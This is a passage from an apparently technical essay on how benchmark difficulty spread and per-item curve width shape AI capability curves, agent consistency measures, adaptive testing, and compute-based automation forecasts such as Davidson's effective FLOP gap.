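where $\lambda$ is the rate of such mistakes. The 50% horizon is $\ln 2/\lambda$ and the 80% horizon is $\ln 1.25/\lambda$, so their ratio is 3.1 for every model, however good. On METR's tasks the ratio is 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5. These curves are too shallow for a single rate of mistakes that applies to all tasks, and a rate that varies between tasks would flatten them.

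The theory does better on Project Euler, where the possible ratios for the three strongest models run from 1.9 to 4.3. Holmes and Schmitt divided each model's problems into six groups by length and compared the groups' average success rates with the exponential curve. Across 22 configurations, the median $R^2$ was 0.92. But a group's average success rate is 50% whether the model solves every problem half the time or solves half of the problems every time. The fit to group averages is therefore little evidence for the mechanism, and Holmes and Schmitt doubt that Project Euler suits it. Solving a problem usually depends on finding one mathematical reduction, after which there is little work left to get wrong. Many of the models had four attempts per problem, so comparing those attempts could test whether the outcomes vary as much as a constant risk implies.

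METR's task set has recently become more varied. On November 20, 2026, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. If a judgment task is much harder for an agent than a coding task that takes people equally long, including both in one curve will make it shallower, even if the agent's result on every task is perfectly repeatable.

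### Run-to-run consistency on other agent tests

Researchers who study the reliability of agents usually report two quantities. The success rate pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, objects that many publications report only pass@1, often from a single run. For two attempts, the agreement follows directly from the two quantities, because attempts disagree exactly when one succeeds and the other fails:

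$$A = 1 - (\text{pass@2} - \text{pass}^2)$$

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none. The sizes of these groups depend on the number of runs. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mixed group contains 33% of tasks after two runs, 71% after six and 82% after ten, even though the agent hasn't changed. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of solving it on all six of six runs. Saying that an agent is inconsistent on a third of its tasks is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs. With six runs, as in METR's current procedure, one third is far below the 71% expected if success rates were evenly spread.

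*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from five runs per task, with 19.3% of individual runs passing. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed all five times. Those 12 were 13.8% of all tasks, which implies that there were 87 tasks and that 63 never passed. These figures imply that two runs would agree on 92% to 94% of the tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard and the overall pass rate were the same, two runs would agree on only 69%.

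Solving the normal model for this lower score gives an upper limit on the spread share of about 93% to 97%. The same results look much less reassuring to someone who wants a dependable agent, because the agent fails some attempts at half of the tasks it can solve. The high agreement comes mostly from the 63 tasks that the agent failed every time.

Average scores hide these changes. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compared new runs with earlier recorded results, scores tended to fall on tasks with a recorded success and rise on tasks with a recorded failure. Each model's average score over all tasks either fell or rose by at most 0.03. Grouping tasks by the result of a single run, which may have been lucky or unlucky, produces this pattern.

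The amount of variation is hard to reproduce. Anthropic's Sonnet went through two rounds of testing in the same configuration. Results varied between attempts on 25.3% of the tasks in a round of 87, and on 46.0% in a round of 50 drawn from those 87. A random selection of 50 would have included about 13 tasks with varying results, but the round of 50 had 23. A spread share calculated from a few dozen tasks can therefore depend a good deal on when the test took place and which tasks it included.

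Consistency also varies with the kind of decision an agent has to make. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts per task and divided the tasks into tiers labeled go, divert and stop. On the stop tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equaled its pass^3, so it solved each task on either all three attempts or none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the stop tier and steadier on the go tier, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks.

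*DMAIC-Bench* interprets the divert results as recurring failures, but a pass^3 of zero cannot show this by itself. An agent with an independent 20% chance of solving each divert task on every attempt would get all three attempts right on only 0.8% of the tasks, so it would often score zero on a small set. Its pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, would be 49%, whereas an agent that always fails the same tasks would have a pass@3 near its single-attempt score.

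A five-attempt score alone doesn't show how much difficulty varies between questions. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If the model always solves the same questions and always fails the others, its single-attempt score is also 62.5%. If all the questions are equally hard for it, its single-attempt score is about 91%, because $0.91^5$ is about 0.625. Publishing the single-attempt score too would show where the model lies between these extremes.

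## What the split means for test design and for forecasts

Benchmark builders choose the items, which determines much of the spread in difficulty. They have less influence on the width of each item's curve, which depends mostly on how models learn and on the scoring rule. Two teams using different items can therefore test the same models and measure quite different rates of progress.

### Choosing the items

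Suppose a benchmark's curve is four orders of magnitude wide, each item's curve is one order wide, and the item thresholds are normally distributed. The table shows how wide the benchmark's curve would be if the team sorted the items by threshold and kept only some of them.

| Items kept | 10–90 width |
|---|---|
| All | 4.0 |
| Easiest quarter and hardest quarter | 5.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.5 |
| Middle half | 1.8 |
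| Middle fifth | 1.2 |

Keeping only items of similar difficulty narrows the curve toward the width of a single item's curve, here one order of magnitude of compute. Selecting items by threshold cannot narrow it further. For the same models, the score on the middle half of the items rises 51 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest point, compared with 26 points on the full set.

Merging an easy test with a hard one widens the curve instead. If two tests each have a curve two orders of magnitude wide, with midpoints three orders apart, the combined curve is 4.3 orders wide. With narrower items, it would also have a plateau in the middle, as in the earlier example with two clusters.

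Test builders often try new questions on current models and drop those that the models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions this way. The effect is close to keeping only the hardest half in the table. Scores start near the bottom and rise faster than they would on the unfiltered questions.

If items are gradual, a test filtered to keep only the items a model failed will include some that the model can solve on another try. When a model that scores 50% on the full set retries the items it failed, it solves 11% of them if the items are one order of magnitude wide, 23% if they are two and 36% if they are three. These percentages equal the share of the full set on which two attempts disagree. Part of an early gain on a newly filtered test can therefore come from chance rather than from better models.

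### Where the items of current benchmarks lie

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* shows the result of such filtering. It covers the 513 text-only multiple-choice items, about a fifth of the exam. The middle 80% of the 29 models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, while the median item had a difficulty of 0.41. A model at −0.26 has a 27% chance of correctly answering an item of median difficulty and discrimination. The test measured ability most precisely at −0.35 and much less precisely above zero, where the strongest models were.

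The mix of subjects also affects the curve. The median difficulty was 1.65 in engineering and 1.47 in physics, but about 0.10 in computer science and in the humanities. The engineering figure is rough because it comes from only 18 items. The same models would score lower on an exam with more engineering questions.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem in 11 older benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is 2 logits above the item's difficulty is 88% of the way from the guessing level to the ceiling. Newer models are stronger than the ones in that study, so these tests probably separate today's best models even less well.

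Zhou and colleagues' fit also gives each item its own ceiling. If nearly every model misses an item, the fit can treat it as very hard or as fairly easy with a low ceiling. Stronger models will eventually solve a very hard item, but they can't rise above a low ceiling, however able they are. The low difficulties that the fit reports might therefore leave out some of the spread.

### Tests that follow the model

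A test with a fixed set of items must trade range against precision. On the benchmark four orders of magnitude wide, with items one order wide, most items are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. That benchmark needs about four times as many items to locate a model at the center as precisely as a test whose items all have their threshold there.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* avoids the trade-off by using computerized adaptive testing, a method from education. It first fitted each item's difficulty and discrimination to the answers of 102 language models. A new model then answers one item at a time, and after each answer the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item at that ability. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative items changed from very easy at the start to very hard at the end.

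It compared this with fixed sets on saved checkpoints of six models. With ten items per benchmark, the correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their estimated performance was 0.48 for fixed sets and 0.76 for adaptively chosen items. With fifty items, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.86. The adaptive estimates also fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next.

An adaptive test gives each model items that it answers correctly about half the time, so the share of correct answers is meaningless as a score, and the model's estimated ability is used instead. If ability rises linearly with log compute, the plot is a straight line instead of an S-curve, and the spread of item difficulty no longer affects its shape. This works only within the range of the item pool. If a model has an ability of 3 and the hardest items have a difficulty near 1, even those items are too easy for it.

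### What a fitted curve assumes about unsolved items

Fitting an S-curve to average scores means assuming that the thresholds of items no model has solved yet continue the pattern of the solved ones.

Suppose two benchmarks consist of step-shaped items. In the first, the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The second has the same easier half, but the thresholds in its harder half are twice as many orders of magnitude from the median. Scores on the two are identical up to 50%, but going from 50% to 90% takes 84 times as much compute on the first benchmark and about 7,000 times as much on the second. A forecaster who has only the scores up to 50% can't tell which of the two curves a benchmark will follow.

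All 29 models failed the same 85 of the 513 Humanity's Last Exam questions, and the study dropped those questions before fitting difficulties. Any forecast of a score above 83% on this set depends on them.

The large number of unsolved questions is also surprising. If the models had guessed at random among five options, the probability that all 29 missed a given question would be $0.8^{29}$, or about 0.15%. We would then expect them all to miss fewer than one of 513 questions. The number of options varies from 2 to 21, but for most of the unsolved questions, either the models must have preferred wrong answers or the official answer is wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found many mislabeled items among those with low discrimination. A mislabeled item has no threshold, and better models may do worse on it.

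The hardest solved items on the exam also tended to have lower discrimination. If this holds up, the score would rise more slowly at the end than at the start, and a symmetrical S-curve would predict a high score too early. However, an item that only one or two of 29 models answered correctly gives little evidence about its discrimination.

### When item-level forecasts do better

Item-level data help most when each item has some models close to its threshold. An analyst can then forecast a score from the thresholds themselves instead of assuming that they follow a smooth distribution, and can predict a plateau where there are no thresholds. The same data can predict the score on a different selection of the same items.

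Repeated attempts extend this a little beyond the items that models usually solve. On a logistic item curve, a success rate $p$ below one half puts the threshold ahead of the model by

$$\frac{\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)}{4.39} \times \text{item width}$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is about one item width below the threshold, and one that succeeds once in a thousand is about 1.6 widths below it. Rare successes therefore give warning of items whose thresholds are two or three orders of magnitude ahead if items are two orders wide, but less than half an order ahead if items are a quarter of an order wide. Item-level forecasts thus extend the least far ahead on benchmarks whose curves are gradual almost entirely because of the spread in item difficulty.

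The estimate also depends on the shape of the item curve's tail. If the curve is normal instead of logistic, a success rate of one in a thousand puts the threshold only 1.2 widths ahead. For an item whose curve is two orders of magnitude wide in compute, the normal and logistic estimates differ by a factor of about five.

Krumdick and colleagues predicted a new model's scores on unseen tasks from a few answers, but under favorable conditions. The 55 models used for fitting had answered every item in those tasks, and the ten test models came from the same collection. The method therefore already had an estimate of each item's difficulty and only had to place a new model among the items. The main analysis also left out models built for long reasoning. Truong and colleagues relied on the same kind of prior answers to predict results on hard questions from easy ones.

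No method can forecast results on an item from earlier models' answers if all of those models failed every attempt or if none has tried the item. The analyst then has to guess from similar items or from the length of the task.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the training compute of their recent closed models, which include the strongest current ones. Outsiders therefore cannot plot those models' benchmark gains against log compute or measure the corresponding item widths and thresholds.

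Forecasters usually plot performance against release date instead of compute. Holmes and Schmitt found that the best 50% horizon on Project Euler problems grew 47-fold in about 345 days. A rise over time combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and longer reasoning, so it can look steep even if success on every item rises gradually with compute.

### The compute gap between a novice and an expert

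Gradual curves matter partly for estimating how much more compute a model needs to go from a novice's level to an expert's. That amount doesn't depend on the spread of item difficulty if people and models share one difficulty scale.

Sharing a scale means that each person corresponds to some level of compute. A novice at level $x_N$ has the same chance on every item as a model trained with that much compute, so

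$$\text{novice's score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j(x_N) = S(x_N)$$

The same holds for an expert at $x_E$. Changing the items changes the two scores and the models' curve, but the curve still passes through the novice's score at $x_N$ and the expert's at $x_E$. The gap $x_E - x_N$ stays the same on every test.

The table shows this for a novice and an expert two orders of magnitude apart. Each item is one order wide, and each test is centered between the two people.

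| Width of the benchmark curve | Novice's score | Expert's score | Points between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all items equally hard) | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| 4 | 26% | 74% | 48 |
| 8 | 37% | 63% | 25 |

The compute gap is a hundredfold in every row, but the number of points it covers varies. Dividing the points by the slope of the curve between the two scores recovers the gap. On a test where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's plot, a 36-point difference between novices and experts would correspond to a thousandfold gap in compute.

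The compute gap between novice and expert depends on the width of individual items. Suppose a novice solves a typical question 12% of the time and an expert solves it 88% of the time. That is a difference of 4 logits, or 0.91 item widths on a logistic item curve. A model would need about 8 times as much compute to cover the distance if the item is one order of magnitude wide, and about 540 times as much if it is three. A benchmark curve four orders wide is compatible with either item width, so its width alone is not enough to predict how long the novice-to-expert stretch will last.

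### Whether people and models find the same items hard

The argument weakens if difficulty varies by different amounts for people and for models, because the compute gap between matching a novice and matching an expert then depends on the choice of items. Suppose that on any single question an expert and a novice differ as much as two models a hundredfold apart in compute. On a test where all items are equally hard, the model that matches the expert's score needs 100 times as much compute as the one that matches the novice's. On a test with items one order of magnitude wide, whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders for people but only 0.75 for models, it needs only about 12 times as much.

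Selecting questions that models fail can also distort the comparison between models and people. If difficulty for models and difficulty for people have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, keeping only the half that is harder for models raises their average threshold by 1.2 orders. The average difficulty for people rises by only 0.6. Models would then need roughly four times as much compute to match a given person as they would on the unfiltered questions.

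The evidence suggests that people and models partly agree on difficulty. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, models failed more often on problems that took people longer. The difficulties that Qu and colleagues fitted to competition math problems also mostly rose with the levels that human annotators assigned.

Holmes and Schmitt then tested how closely the two scales match. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, had suggested that the time an AI system needs to find a proof grows much faster with the proof's length than the time a person needs. They fitted

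$$t_{\text{machine}} = a\,t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

with the number of tokens generated per correct answer as the machine's time. Gowers's idea implies $b$ above 1, but 20 of the 25 model configurations had $b$ below 1. GPT-5.4 had a value of 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost it only 4.4 times as many tokens. Human time explained 54% of the variation in its log token cost.

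This fits the case in which difficulty varies less for models than for people, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The fit used only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it leaves out the hardest ones, which Holmes and Schmitt note that models still fail. Models may spend many tokens checking easy answers, which would flatten the slope. Project Euler rewards fast programming, which models are unusually good at. The human times start when a problem is published, not when a solver begins working on it. Finally, the cost of generating tokens measures effort after training and is only a rough guide to training compute.

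In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed others that take people about equally long, so the two scales can differ widely on single tasks. Errors in the human times may explain some of this, but probably not all. The novice–expert calculation is therefore better suited to averages over many similar tasks than to single tasks.

### Thresholds for the tasks of an economy

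Some forecasters treat the whole economy as a benchmark. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses as its items all cognitive tasks that people do for pay, each weighted by its economic value in 2020. The aggregate curve plots the share of this work that AI could readily perform against effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

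Davidson's best guess is that AI trained with $10^{32}$ effective FLOP could perform 20% of the tasks, and with $10^{36}$ all of them. The distance between the two, four orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap. The model's code derives the other thresholds from these numbers:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $10^{30.6}$ |
| 10% | $10^{31.1}$ |
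| 20% | $10^{32.0}$ |
| 50% | $10^{33.7}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36.0}$ |

The 10–90 width of this curve is about 4.4 orders of magnitude. It assumes that AI either can or cannot perform each task, so every task is a step and the spread share is 1. If each task had a width of two orders, the rule of squared widths would give a total width of only about 4.8 orders. The last few percent of the curve would change more, because gradual tasks have no point at which AI performs all of them reliably.

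The evidence for the gap is thin, and Davidson gives a range of one to eight orders of magnitude. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. Trends in GPT models suggested that they would solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. Economic tasks vary more than benchmark items.

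Comparing human brains gives a smaller gap. If a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, a tenfold larger one would add about 120, so crossing the gap would take perhaps one or two orders of magnitude more training compute. This applies the novice–expert argument to the economy, and it fails in the same way. As Davidson notes, AI may be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so a limited system could automate many tasks early.

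The gap matters because the simulation converts it into time. Human investment alone is expected to cover about half an order of magnitude per year, so a gap of four orders would take eight years. When the simulation also included AI's effect on its own development and uncertainty about the inputs, the median time from 20% to 100% of tasks fell to about three years.

One objection to the shape of the threshold distribution is that the code stretches all thresholds by the same factor when the gap grows. If a user leaves the 20% point at $10^{32}$ but raises the 100% point to $10^{39}$, the thresholds for the easiest tasks fall, and 6% of tasks need only about a tenth as much compute as before. Because the model assumes that investment surges at 6%, the surge comes about two and a half years earlier, although the user has only made the hardest tasks harder. A critic who found this rewrote the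 code to hold the lower thresholds fixed.

The same critic doubts that the simulation is good evidence about the real world without separate reasons to believe its assumptions. Progress on the harder tasks might depend on good training data, which the model leaves out. Automation might also create new tasks that AI cannot do, which a fixed distribution of thresholds does not account for.

Later users kept the structure but changed the numbers. One set the compute needed for all tasks at $3 \times 10^{29}$ and the gap at two orders of magnitude. A later update raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold per year. Growth of four orders of magnitude takes ten years at the old rate and less than four years at the new one. The update also lowered the compute needed for all tasks to about $10^{32}$, because AI systems could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of the tasks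 in AI research.

That second change estimates the top of the curve from the bottom, so its result depends heavily on the assumed spread. In the original code, the 100% point lies 1.36 gaps above the 5% point. If current models can perform 5% of the tasks, full automation is 1.4 orders of magnitude away with a gap of one order, 5.4 with a gap of four, and 10.9 with a gap of eight.

In GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, growing compute also automates more and more tasks. The model assumes that any task becomes automatable once enough compute and innovation accumulate, and it projects enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions. If some tasks have a ceiling, as mislabeled benchmark items do, the share of automated work would level off below 100% no matter how much compute was built.
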